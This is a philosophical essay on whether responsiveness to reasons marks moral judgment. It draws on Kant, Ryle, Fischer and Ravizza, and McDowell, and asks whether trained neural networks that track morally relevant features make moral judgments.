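# Responsiveness to reasons as the mark of moral judgment, in people and in neural networks

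## When right behaviour counts as moral judgment

Moral judgment is the capacity to decide whether an action is right or wrong, required or merely allowed, and the term also refers to the individual verdicts reached. People, animals and machines can all behave well without this capacity. A guide dog stops at the kerb and a speed limiter keeps a lorry within the law, but few people would say that either has a view about road safety. Philosophers often say that what is missing in such cases is responsiveness to reasons, but they disagree about what that requires. Their disagreement now bears on neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples and can give sensible answers to moral questions that were not in those examples.

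### The honest shopkeeper

The standard case comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which describes a merchant who keeps one fixed price for everybody, so that a child buys as cheaply as anyone else. Kant says that people are honestly served, but that this gives no ground for thinking the merchant acted from principles of honesty, since his own advantage required the same conduct. Later versions usually turn him into a shopkeeper who gives correct change because it is good for business. Velleman adds a second shopkeeper, who gives the same change but would rather shortchange his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden.

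Giving correct change does not show what motivated the shopkeeper or whether he made any moral judgment at all. He may believe that shortchanging is wrong and still care only about his takings, or he may never have considered whether it is wrong. Kant is interested in the motive, because the action's moral worth, the credit its agent deserves, depends on it, but whether the man made a moral judgment is a separate question.

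Kant also has a practical worry about conduct that fits the moral law but isn't done for its sake. He calls it "only contingent and precarious", because other motives will sometimes produce lawful actions but more often unlawful ones. The "more often" is a guess about human affairs, and a shop with loyal customers might stay honest for a century on commercial grounds alone. But those grounds depend on circumstances. Kant says that the prudent merchant keeps to a fixed price where there is much trade. At a lonely inn whose guests never return, the same man would no longer have a commercial reason to be honest, and an observer who had watched him only in a busy town could not have predicted what he would do there.

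### Reasons and judgments

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent actually acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity in children, which is a normative reason for it and may also be the minister's motivating reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Similarly, the shopkeeper has a normative reason to hand over the money, because it belongs to the customer, but his motivating reason is that honesty draws trade. That is a good commercial reason, but it is not what makes shortchanging wrong.

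An explanation of an action differs from both a normative reason for it and the consideration the agent acts on. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her supposed infidelity gives him no normative reason for anything, though it is the consideration he acts on. The fact that he believes her unfaithful explains the killing. This distinction matters for machines in particular, because an engineer could explain a program's output completely, down to the last multiplication, without settling whether the program produced it in light of any consideration.

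Normative reasons can also conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass somebody is a reason to keep quiet. Other facts bear on what to do without favouring any action. In an example from Kauppinen's *Favoring*, one person is in trouble and another is able to help. The trouble is a reason for the second person to help. Philosophers call the ability an enabler, because it is not itself a reason to help, but without it the trouble would not be one either.

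In *Reasons for Non-Agents*, Watkins (2024) disputes the widely held view that only agents have reasons, and with it the stronger view that only beings capable of judgment have them. Watkins argues that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when smoke reaches it and for a Venus flytrap to close on its prey. If that is correct, a thing can have a reason to do something and reliably do it without making any judgment.

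"Moral judgment" has a loose use and a strict one. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, observes that writers on machine ethics often apply the phrase to any output with moral significance, such as a risk score, a diagnosis or a car's braking. In the strict sense, used here, a moral judgment is a verdict that something is right, wrong, good or bad. Sparks argues that a machine built to follow a moral theory would not thereby make such judgments, even if the theory were true. A machine that maximised happiness, for example, would also have to be able to ask whether maximising happiness is right. This test is demanding, since many people call cruelty wrong without ever having questioned their own standards, and it is hard to establish whether they could if pressed. Less contentiously, a verdict need not come at the end of a conscious argument. As Kauppinen remarks, people can be responsive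 to considerations without explicit thought.

### Why "disposition" is not the opposite of "judgment"

An honest person's capacity to judge that he should give correct change is a disposition, just as the shopkeeper's tendency to give it is, so the word "disposition" does not distinguish them. A behavioural disposition is a standing tendency to produce certain behaviour in certain conditions, whatever explains it. Glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even while it sits untouched on a shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists "ability" and "capacity" among the words that philosophers have used for much the same thing. A sleeping magistrate has the capacity to judge cases, which means roughly that she would judge them if she were awake and somebody brought them to her. Virtues are dispositions too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's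 *Virtue Ethics*, and part of having one is accepting certain considerations wholeheartedly as reasons. By that measure, someone who deals fairly only because honesty is the best policy has a disposition to deal fairly, but not the one that makes a person honest.

We still need to settle which dispositions qualify. Ryle (1949) worked on the same problem for intelligence in *The Concept of Mind*. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but nobody calls them intelligent. Ryle says that they satisfy criteria, whereas an intelligent performer applies them. A parrot might squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises that entail it, and we could not tell the parrot from a logician by the sound alone.

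Ryle looks for the difference in what else the performer can do, rather than in a hidden mental event behind the performance. Suppose a soldier hits the bull's eye and the spectators wonder whether it was luck. If he has the skill, he will hit on or near the mark again when the wind rises or the target moves, and he can advise the man beside him on how to allow for the wind. A reflex or a habit is "single-track", with one kind of response to one kind of occasion, whereas knowing how to shoot shows itself in indefinitely many ways, and each attempt modifies the next. The moral counterpart would be someone who helps an injured stranger, and who also objects when others walk past, makes amends after failing to help, and can see that a case nobody has described to her calls for the same response.

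Philosophers disagree about how much this variety matters. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, deny that Ryle thinks of skill as a more complex habit. On their reading, he thinks skill and habit differ in kind, because proper learning gives the pupil a new form of agency as well as more complex behaviour. If they are right, a wide range of apt performances is good evidence of a skill, but the skill does not consist in that range. Ryle himself treats a modest assortment of performances as enough to establish beyond reasonable doubt that a man is a skilled marksman.

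Behaviour can suggest a capacity that is absent or hide one that is present. In an example about dispositions from the philosopher David Lewis, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man who hates the sound of struck styrofoam stands within earshot and will tear the dish apart if he hears it. The dish would therefore break if struck, as a fragile one would. Some philosophers say that the dish really is disposed to break while he is there. Either way, it is not fragile, because it would break only through his intervention. Similarly, a clerk whose manager stands beside him and corrects his change always gives customers the right amount, but the honesty is the manager's. Conversely, packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking, and exhaustion can keep a perceptive nurse from noticing what she normally would.

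### How a neural network learns from examples

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple calculations. To handle text, it receives numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The calculations use adjustable numbers called weights. A small network has thousands of them, and a large one has many billions. Before training, the weights are often random and the output is worthless. The network's trainers supply examples that pair an input with the desired output. A training procedure measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, start with the same procedure, using the next piece of a text as the desired output.

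Training produces a function, which assigns an output to every possible input, including those that no example covered. Nobody writes this function down, and the examples do not determine it. This is called underdetermination by training data. Suppose that ten yes-or-no facts describe each case and that every case calls for a yes or a no. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases. If the examples cover 1,000 of them, the other 24 can still receive any combination of answers, so 2²⁴ different functions, nearly 17 million, agree with every example. In realistic problems the examples cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so far more functions fit them, and networks are flexible enough to realise a great many of these. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) combines the mathematical results that neural networks can approximate arbitrary functions and that a fit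 to the training inputs is compatible with any behaviour on unseen ones.

Yet trained networks often do well on new inputs, so something besides the examples must determine which function they learn. This is called inductive bias, and "bias" is not a criticism here. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the argument to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Fitting the examples never favours one generalisation over another that also fits them, so a learner that relied only on the examples could not make predictions about new cases. Any learner that does make such predictions therefore has some bias. Having a bias doesn't guarantee success, because at least one function that fits the examples is wrong about every new case.

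Part of the bias comes from a network's architecture, or how its calculations are connected. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, learn to classify images from fewer examples than plainer designs need. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) examines the starting weights as a second source. With the architecture unchanged, well-chosen starting weights let a network learn a new task from far less data than random ones do. The bias can favour some functions without ruling out others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes such "soft" biases as preferences among solutions that fit the data equally well. Its example is a curve-fitting program that can use any power of x but is penalised more for higher powers, so it bends the curve only as much as it needs to fit the data.

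Neural networks have roughly this kind of preference, in that they tend to fit their data with simple functions. This helps with much real-world data, but *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that it is not always best. Its experiments adapted a small component of the network to each dataset, which changed the strength of the preference and improved results on some tasks.

### The driver and the injured stranger

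An example shows how these points apply to morality. A driver has promised to collect a friend from the station. On the way, she passes a stranger lying injured beside the road. Should she stop?

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, receive short descriptions of such cases and answer either "stop" or "drive on". In all their training cases the promise is an ordinary one and nobody else is there to help, so the right answer depends on whether the stranger needs help. The descriptions also happen to mention blood when, and only when, the stranger needs help. Both networks learn to answer every training case correctly, but A's output depends on how badly off the stranger is, while B's depends on whether the description mentions blood.

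| Case | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Training: a cyclist bleeds heavily from a fall | Stop | Stop |
| Training: a walker rests on the verge | Drive on | Drive on |
| New: a man has collapsed with a stroke, with no blood | Stop | Drive on |
| New: an unhurt actor in stage blood waits for a bus | Drive on | Stop |

B is like the merchant in the busy town. The wrong guide and the right one agree in all its training cases, and the stroke, like the lonely inn, is where they differ. Nothing in the examples favours A over B, so if training produces one and not the other, inductive bias is the reason. A bias towards simple functions might well produce B, because spotting a word is an easier computation than assessing a person's condition. A network that had already learned from a large body of text which conditions are dangerous might become A instead. Adding bloodless strokes to the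 examples would rule out B, but not a third network that tracks a longer list of alarming words.

Besides need, the relevant considerations include the severity of the injury, whether other people are already helping, and the importance of the promise. A friend who can take a taxi has a weaker claim on the driver than one who will miss a kidney transplant. The colour of the stranger's coat and the order in which the sentences describe the scene do not matter, and a verdict that changed with either would depend on something other than the reasons in the case. These lists hold only for ordinary versions of the story. A coat's colour could matter if it marked its wearer as a paramedic at work, and some philosophers deny that any finite set of rules could cover every such exception.

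If a network's answers varied with severity, the presence of other helpers and the weight of the promise, but not with the coat, and stayed right in cases far from any in its training, the network would track the reasons for stopping. It would respond, and not by accident, to the facts that are those reasons. But it might do so without treating the stranger's need as counting in favour of stopping, just as a thermometer tracks the temperature without treating it as a reason for anything. Is tracking the right facts enough for moral judgment, or must a judge also treat those facts as reasons?

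## Fischer and Ravizza: a pattern of responses across possible cases

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave one of the most detailed accounts of responsiveness to reasons in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The book is about moral responsibility, or when someone is a fair target for resentment, gratitude and similar reactions to what she did. On their account, she is responsible only if she acted from a process that was her own and that would have responded to reasons for acting differently in a suitable range of other circumstances. Responsiveness to reasons is therefore a pattern of responses across possible cases, most of which never happen.

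### From the agent's alternatives to the actual process

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described cases that seem to show that people can be responsible for something they could not have avoided doing. Hu gives a typical one in *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance*. Jones is considering whether to cheat in an exam. A neuroscientist named Black has secretly implanted a chip that lets him monitor Jones's brain and control his decisions. If Jones shows any inclination not to cheat, Black will make him cheat. Jones decides to cheat for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided cheating, but many philosophers judge him responsible because the chip contributed nothing to what he did.

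The case is a problem for anyone who explains responsibility by responsiveness to reasons. Suppose Jones had learned that another student would take the blame. This might have stopped him if he had no chip, but with the chip, Black would have taken over when Jones began to waver. Jones would therefore cheat no matter what reasons he had not to, so he seems as unresponsive to reasons as a puppet.

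According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Fischer's solution is to look only at the part of Jones that actually produced the decision, which is his ordinary deliberation. We can ask what decision it would have produced given other reasons if Black were absent. Fischer and Ravizza call the process that leads to an action its "mechanism", which could be deliberation, hypnosis or an overwhelming craving. Jones's deliberation may be responsive to reasons even though Jones, with the chip in his head, is not.

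Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. An agent with regulative control has real access to alternatives. Guidance control requires only that the action come from the agent's own suitably responsive mechanism, so Jones can have it. The possible cases in the account describe how the mechanism that actually operated is disposed to respond, not options that were open to him. Fischer concludes that people could be responsible even if the past and the laws of nature determined everything they did.

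### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Nobody responds to every reason, so Fischer and Ravizza have to specify how much responsiveness is enough. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the third chapter of their book, they reject one standard as too strong and another as too weak, and settle on one in between.

Under the strong standard, if the agent had a sufficient reason to do otherwise, meaning one good enough to justify the other course, the agent would recognise it and act on it. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, give an example that shows why this standard is too demanding. Thomas has promised to collect a friend from the airport. He knows that he is obliged to go, but he stays at home because one of his favourite films is on television. He fails the strong standard because he had sufficient reason to go and did not act on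 it, yet his stranded friend may fairly resent him. The standard would likewise excuse everyone else who knowingly does wrong.

The weak standard requires only one possible case in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza held this view in their earlier work, and Whiteley (1992) criticised it in a thesis on their theory. One case is not enough, because it could be a fluke. For example, a buyer who would refuse a ticket at exactly $1,000 but accept it at any other price would meet the weak standard.

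Moderate responsiveness sets a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. Fischer and Ravizza call the capacity to recognise reasons "receptivity" and the capacity to choose and act according to them "reactivity". A mechanism is moderately responsive if an agent acting from it would recognise reasons, some of them moral, in an understandable pattern, and would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible case.

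The same definition can take the form of a condition over possible cases. Suppose that an agent did A, and let K be the kind of mechanism that produced her action. Three sets of cases matter:

- S contains the possible cases in which K operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do something other than A. Cyr, in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, adds that these cases must have the same laws of nature as the actual world.
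- R contains the cases in S in which she recognises that reason.
- D contains the cases in R in which she does something else because of it.

K is moderately responsive to reasons if and only if R forms an understandable pattern that includes moral reasons (regular receptivity) and D has at least one member (weak reactivity). The weak standard also requires one case in D, so moderate responsiveness is the weak standard with a pattern of recognition added. Thomas can meet the moderate standard even though the evening of the broken promise belongs to R but not to D, because he would have left the house if it had been burning down, and that case belongs to D.

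Both conditions hold the mechanism fixed. If Thomas would go to the airport only under hypnosis, we learn nothing from that about the process that kept him on the sofa.

Only one of the two conditions requires moral reasons. According to *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008), some of the reasons the agent can recognise must be moral, but the reason she would act on need not be. A thief who sees that theft wrongs its victims, but would refrain only for fear of the police, can therefore be responsible for stealing. A clever agent who could see no reasons except his own advantage would not be responsible, and philosophers have sometimes described psychopaths this way.

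### The price of a ticket

Coates and Swenson illustrate regular receptivity with an example adapted from Fischer and Ravizza. Eric is thinking about buying a ticket to the Super Bowl. He recognises a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy, but would not recognise $1,001, $1,002, $2,000 or $5,000 as one. He would look sensible if we observed only his response to $1,000, but his responses to the higher prices show that he has not grasped why $1,000 counts against buying.

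He has missed a relation between cases. A price counts against buying the ticket because money spent on it is not available for anything else, and this reason gets stronger as the price rises. Anyone who understands it and finds $1,000 too much must also find every higher price too much, if nothing else changes. Todd and Tognazzini make the same point with a concert ticket. Someone pays $50, and would have recognised that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was. They think we should conclude that the buyer is not responsible for the purchase, unless some story makes sense of this pattern.

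Fischer and Ravizza have an imagined outsider judge which patterns make sense. The outsider knows the agent's values and beliefs and can question him afterwards. A buyer with plenty of money who thought 1,001 a lucky number could offer the outsider an explanation, but Fischer and Ravizza also want the pattern to be grounded in reality, so the agent's belief in his explanation is not enough. They allow for some mistakes, since everyone makes them, but don't specify how many are too many. Coates and Swenson describe Larry, who has little spare money and finds $1,000 too expensive but not $500. His pattern is harder to understand than that of someone equally poor who would find both prices too high, but it is not plainly irrational, as Eric's is.

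The test also applies to morality. Suppose the driver who passes an injured stranger on her way to the station would stop for a man with a broken leg, but not for a man with a broken leg and a head wound. Unless she has an explanation, such as an ambulance already at the second man's side, she has missed something about why the broken leg mattered. Unlike prices, the stranger's need, the driver's promise and the presence of other helpers do not lie on a single scale, so the outsider has to know how they bear on one another before he can tell a sensible pattern from a strange one.

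### Making the mechanism one's own

Guidance control requires more than a responsive mechanism, because somebody else might have installed the mechanism. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2000) describes Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion until a surgeon secretly implants new preferences that make her firmly oppose it. The new preferences are responsive to reasons, because she would support abortion if she came to recognise good reason to do so. Fischer and Ravizza still deny that she is responsible for acting on them, at least at first, because her choices are not yet her own.

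In their view, a mechanism becomes an agent's own when she takes responsibility for it, which people usually do gradually as they grow up. Cyr lists three conditions for taking responsibility. She must see that her choices have effects in the world, accept that she is a fair target for what the philosopher Peter Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, and base this view of herself on evidence. Mary could meet these conditions later, for example by finding out about the surgery and accepting the outcome.

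Philosophers have challenged both the idea and its details. Michael Bratman suggests that a surgeon who implants preferences that respond strongly to reasons may have acted wrongly and still produced a responsible agent. Alfred Mele imagines Phil, who concludes after long reflection that nobody deserves praise or blame. Phil still cares about other people's welfare and acts accordingly, but he fails the second condition because he doesn't accept that he is a fair target for resentment. It seems strange that a man could escape responsibility by adopting a philosophical theory. In 2006 Fischer said he was willing to consider dropping that condition. The remaining conditions would require an agent to see that her choices make a difference and to have evidence for thinking so.

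### Weak reactivity and the man who stays at home

Mele's other example concerns D's requirement of a single possible case. Fred is so afraid of leaving home that he has not gone out for ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding. If his house had been on fire that day, he would have left, because he fears fires even more, and he would have gone on to the wedding. That one possible case satisfies weak reactivity, so under the theory Fred is responsible for staying at home. Mele doubts this, because Fred is not to blame for his phobia and only something as frightening as a fire would get him out.

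In their reply, Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible but deny that this makes him blameworthy. A person can be responsible for a morally neutral act, and blame is a further question. They would be inclined not to blame Fred. They also want to distinguish him from someone whose urge is literally irresistible, or whose brain somebody else is controlling.

The distinction rests on their claim that "reactivity is all of a piece": if a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, it can react to all of them. Fred's response to the fire would then show that he could also have responded to the wedding. This is the weakest part of the theory, and many commentators have criticised it. The fire shows that Fred can overcome his fear for one reason, but not that he could have overcome it for the wedding. Fischer later added that an agent who can react to any reason may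 still find it very difficult to do so in a particular context, which concedes much of Mele's objection.

Several philosophers have therefore tried to strengthen the requirement. Coates and Swenson report that Michael McKenna asks for more than one case of reacting to a reason, but less than the broad pattern required for receptivity. Adding cases would exclude Fred only if they involved reasons of ordinary strength, since he might also flee from a flood or a gas leak. Fischer was open to such a change. He suggested that we could think of reactions to reasons as lying in inner and outer "spheres", and that those in the outer spheres might not count towards responsibility. He admitted that the borders would be hard to draw.

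Coates and Swenson treat responsibility as a matter of degree, so they don't need to draw a sharp boundary. They propose that agents are more responsible the more closely the actual situation resembles the nearest possible one in which they act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. They compare Thomas with Marcia, who also fails to collect a friend from the airport, because depression makes it hard for her to get off the couch. Marcia would leave her flat if it were on fire, or if a credible caller offered her a million dollars to go out, so she passes the test of weak reactivity. But those circumstances differ greatly from her actual ones, whereas Thomas would have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or if something else had been on television. The proposal therefore implies that Thomas deserves more blame than Marcia, as most people would say, and that Fred would have very little responsibility.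 It depends on judgments of overall similarity, and Coates and Swenson offer no formula for making them.

Receptivity also comes in degrees. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store, and each would have held back if they had noticed a security camera. They are equally reactive, but a teenager usually recognises a narrower range of moral reasons and applies them less consistently. Coates and Swenson infer that Alexandra is less responsible than Davis. The same reasoning seems to excuse a bigot who cannot see why he should treat people equally. Coates and Swenson accept that it excuses him somewhat, but not much if his own earlier choices made him less able to recognise moral reasons.

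### Blindness to the reason that matters

Todd and Tognazzini raise a problem about receptivity that matters even more for moral judgment. In their example, Tony slaps you in the face to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours as a reason not to slap you. His mechanism is receptive to reasons across a huge range of cases and can react to them, so by Fischer and Ravizza's definition he is responsible for slapping you, even though he could not have recognised the only reason against it.

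Fischer and Ravizza might answer that such a peculiar gap makes the whole pattern unintelligible. But then Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows why he shouldn't. They might instead say that receptivity, like reactivity, is all of a piece, but that would rule out local blindness, which seems possible. A more attractive reply is that receptivity is uniform within each type of reason. If a friend said he could see why he should have kept a promise to Jim but not one to Jill, we would suspect him of being stubborn. This does not solve the problem, because Tony could be blind to pain of every kind and receptive to all other reasons. If pain were the only reason against an action, he would miss it.

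Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the theory needs another condition, which they call receptivity to the actual reason. There must be a possible case in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it. The original definition concerns only whether the mechanism works well in general. Their condition also covers the agent's actual situation, because a mechanism that works well in general may still leave the agent unable to recognise the reason present there.

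### What stays the same from case to case

Every version of the test holds the mechanism fixed, so we need to know when two cases involve the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza admit they have no worked-out theory of this. They rely on distinctions that seem natural to them, such as the one between ordinary practical reasoning and reasoning that somebody is manipulating electronically.

Whether someone seems responsive to reasons depends greatly on how we describe the mechanism behind the action. If we describe Thomas's mechanism in complete detail, including his every thought that evening, he will seem unresponsive, because that exact process could not have led him to the airport. If we describe it merely as "deliberation", almost any adult will seem responsive, because almost any adult who deliberates can be moved by something. Fred's case has the same difficulty. He may run from the fire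 through the process that keeps him indoors on other days, or panic may replace that process. Mele's objection requires the process to be the same, and Fischer and Ravizza accept that it is, but nothing in their theory determines whether it is.

Carl Ginet suggests doing without mechanisms. We could instead ask whether the agent, just as she was when she acted, would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons. For Jones, this would mean keeping the dispositions he actually had and ignoring those Black would have given him. Fischer likes the idea but suspects the problem will return, because we would then have to say what counts as the agent "as he actually was".

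The philosopher Nicole Vincent changes the test in another way. She asks whether a mechanism responds to reasons often enough over a period of time in the actual world, rather than how it would behave at one moment in many possible worlds. She wants a better justification for blame and punishment than bare possibilities would allow. Her version would also be easier to apply, because we can inspect a person's history but not other possible worlds. But a history includes only the reasons the person happened to encounter, so it might never show how Kant's merchant would trade at the lonely inn.

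### Do unrealised possibilities matter?

Carolina Sartorio objects that merely possible responses are irrelevant to what a person actually did. She compares two killers. Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but he would have held back if he had learned that Furt had five children who depended on him. Insensitive Frank shoots his own enemy for a similar motive, and the same discovery would not have stopped him. Neither victim has children, so neither man makes that discovery. Fischer and Ravizza's account implies that only Frank is responsive to reasons, yet the two shootings seem to have had the same kinds of causes. The difference between the men, like Black's chip, appears to have played no part in what happened, and Frankfurt's case was meant to show that such factors don't affect responsibility.

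Sartorio's own solution counts the absence of reasons among the causes of an action. Frank shoots partly because Furt has no dependent children, but that absence is not among the causes of Insensitive Frank's shooting. Hu objects that if absences are causes, then the absence of brutal intruders is among the causes of a quiet weekend at home, and that there is no good way to exclude such causes.

Hu's alternative starts from David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Frank shoots because he believes, among other things, that Furt should be killed. He would reconsider this belief if he learned about the children, whereas Insensitive Frank would keep his. According to functionalism, a widely held theory, a belief is defined partly by how it tends to interact with other mental states. So the two men hold different beliefs, even though the same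 sentence expresses both, and each belief actually causes a shooting. Calling Frank responsive to reasons therefore describes the kind of belief that caused him to shoot. Hu compares Insensitive Frank's belief to the delusion of a patient who is certain that an impostor has replaced his friend and whom no evidence can persuade otherwise.

This is a good reply if the difference between the men lies in the beliefs that moved them. If they respond differently to the same news, they must already differ in some way, but the difference could lie in a part of the mind that was inactive during the shooting. Hu's argument rules this out only by assuming that openness to evidence is part of the belief itself, and someone who rejects functionalism need not accept that.

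### From responsibility to judgment

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about responsibility for an action, which is different from judging the action right or wrong. A man who snaps at a cyclist without thinking may be responsible for his rudeness even though he made no judgment about it. Marcia may judge correctly that she ought to go to the airport and still not go.

To get a criterion of judgment, we would have to apply the definition to the process that produces a verdict. We would consider possible cases in which the considerations support a different verdict, and ask whether the process reaches that verdict because of them. The criterion would not need reactivity in the original sense, which is about turning recognised reasons into action. Fred's phobia, for example, does not stop him from judging that he should attend the wedding. The criterion probably would not need ownership either.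 Mary's new opinion about abortion came from a surgeon, but if she can weigh considerations and revise the opinion in response to them, it is hard to deny that she is making a moral judgment, even if nobody should hold her to account for it yet.

Moral judgment would require a more demanding kind of receptivity than responsibility does. For responsibility, it is enough that some of the reasons an agent can recognise are moral, but someone who understood promises and could not see that pain matters would be in no position to judge a case of cruelty. Todd and Tognazzini's condition therefore matters even more here than in the theory they wrote it for. A judge must be able to recognise the considerations that bear on the case before her, however well she judges other cases.

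Todd and Tognazzini explain receptivity as the ability to recognise that certain facts count for or against an action. The largest gap is that this definition leaves open whether recognition requires treating facts as reasons or only tracking them. Fischer and Ravizza can take the ability for granted because they are asking which people are responsible, but we can't assume it when we ask whether a dog or a neural network makes moral judgments.

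Fischer and Ravizza also do not specify which patterns are the right ones. Their definition relies on an outside observer who can tell whether a series of responses makes sense, but they give him no rule to apply. He hardly needs one for ticket prices. In moral cases, he must recognize without a rule that a promise matters less when a life is at stake, or that an injury gives the driver less reason to help when a doctor is already treating the victim. The theory therefore depends on the observer's own sensitivity to reasons, which it does not explain.

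## McDowell: virtue as a perceptual sensitivity to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza give their imagined observer no rule for telling sensible patterns of response from strange ones. The philosopher John McDowell thinks that no such rule exists and that good people manage without one. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that a virtuous person has learned to see what each situation requires of her, and that her virtue consists in this ability. Like Aristotle, he begins with the virtuous person and explains right conduct through the way she sees things, whereas many moral theories begin with principles of right conduct and then describe virtue as a tendency to follow them.

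### The kind person and the lioness

When a colleague has had bad news and needs company, a kind person stays because the situation requires it. McDowell argues that since this is her own reason for staying, she must be aware of it, and so she must be sensitive to such requirements. A lioness defends her cubs reliably, but McDowell says that we call her courageous only by courtesy, because she acts from instinct. The kind person reliably gets these requirements right, so he says that she knows what the situation requires. He calls her sensitivity a sort of perceptual capacity, though he adds that seeing a hard case correctly can take a lot of effort.

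The kind person need not have the concept of kindness. She can simply think of staying as "the thing to do", and she may think of her brave and fair actions in the same way, though a more articulate observer can sort them under separate virtues. But she does need some such thought. She sees her colleague's distress as calling for something, whereas a thermometer only tracks the temperature.

McDowell then argues that kindness is nothing more than this sensitivity:

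1. When someone acts from kindness, the fact that the situation requires it is her whole reason. If she needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, she would not be acting from kindness.
2. Her awareness of the requirement therefore explains her action completely.
3. Her sensitivity explains why she is aware of such requirements, so it explains all her kind actions.
4. The virtue of kindness is, by definition, the state that explains a person's kind actions.
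5. Kindness is therefore the sensitivity.

The first step excludes Kant's merchant, who needs the incentive of trade. The second is open to doubt, as McDowell admits in a note, because two people might have the same reason but only one might act on it.

McDowell also argues that the virtues are inseparable. Suppose a teacher is awarding a prize that one pupil has earned and another will be miserable without. If she attended only to feelings, she would wrongly give it to the second pupil. McDowell thinks a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, so a truly kind teacher must see that the first pupil's right to the prize matters more here than the second pupil's misery. She therefore cannot be fully kind without being sensitive to fairness. Since any two kinds of consideration can arise in the same situation, he concludes that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all, and that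 "kindness" and "fairness" name different exercises of a single sensitivity.

The premise is debatable, since people often describe someone as kind but unfair. But the conclusion is plausible as a claim about moral judgment, even if it is too strict as a claim about character. Tony, who could not see your pain as a reason not to slap you, would also misjudge questions about fairness and promises whenever the right answer depended on how much you would suffer.

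### Silencing

McDowell argues that someone who walks away from a person in need does not see the situation quite as a kind person does. He may know in a way what he should do, but a competing desire clouds his view of it. This answers the objection that someone could see exactly what the kind person sees and still not help, in which case her virtue would be more than a sensitivity and would have to include something extra, such as a desire to help.

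This reply relies on Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence. A continent person does the right thing but has to overcome an inclination to do something else. McDowell thinks that we lose this distinction if we imagine a brave person weighing the danger against the reasons to stand firm. If he counts the danger as a reason to run, he might as well feel an inclination to run that is just as strong, which would make him merely continent. The brave man still cares about his own survival. But when courage requires him to stay, McDowell thinks this requirement "silences" the danger instead of outweighing it, so that the danger is no reason at all for him to leave.

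Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, discusses another of McDowell's examples, in which someone has a chance to be unfaithful to a partner. A continent person sees an opportunity, decides against it and feels that he has lost something. A temperate person might enjoy the affair as much as he would, but she does not see it as an opportunity.

A virtuous person for whom some reasons are silenced still considers how much is at stake. McDowell says in a note that whether courage requires facing a risk depends partly on the size of the risk compared with the importance of the goal. The risk is no reason to run only when courage requires facing it. Similarly, the driver who passes an injured stranger on her way to the station would have to consider how important her promise is in seeing what to do. If she sees that she must stop, an ordinary promise gives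 her no reason to drive on. McDowell could say that the promise still gives her a reason to telephone her friend, but none to leave the stranger. This could answer the objection that his view is too strong because she still owes her friend an explanation.

Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, objects that real people are not like this. Someone who finds a wallet may know that he should return it and still want to keep it. McDowell has to say that a person who acts against his own best judgment, which philosophers call akrasia, sees the situation differently from the virtuous person. Cadilha thinks this gives virtuous people a different kind of mind from everyone else. The virtuous person has a single state that is both a belief and a desire, which some philosophers call a "besire", whereas other people have separate beliefs and desires that can conflict. In a 1978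 article, McDowell conceded that he was describing an ideal and that the best conduct we usually meet is partly continence. Cadilha replies that a useful ethical theory must be relevant to real agents.

The objection is good if silencing is meant to be necessary for moral judgment. If a man longs to keep the wallet but weighs the owner's claim against his own debts and decides that he must return it, he has surely judged that keeping it would be wrong. We can accept that moral judgment requires sensitivity to reasons and treat silencing as a mark of perfect virtue.

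### Why rules are not enough

McDowell holds that no finite set of rules, applied mechanically, captures what morality requires in every case, a thesis called uncodifiability. On this view, even if virtue is knowledge, neither the virtuous person nor any other reasonable adult could reduce her moral outlook to rules from which her judgments follow by deduction. However carefully she drew up her rules, she would meet cases where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind. For example, "Stop for anyone who is injured" and "This man is injured" together entail that she should stop. But the rule fails when a doctor is already helping, and an exception for doctors fails when the doctor is drunk.

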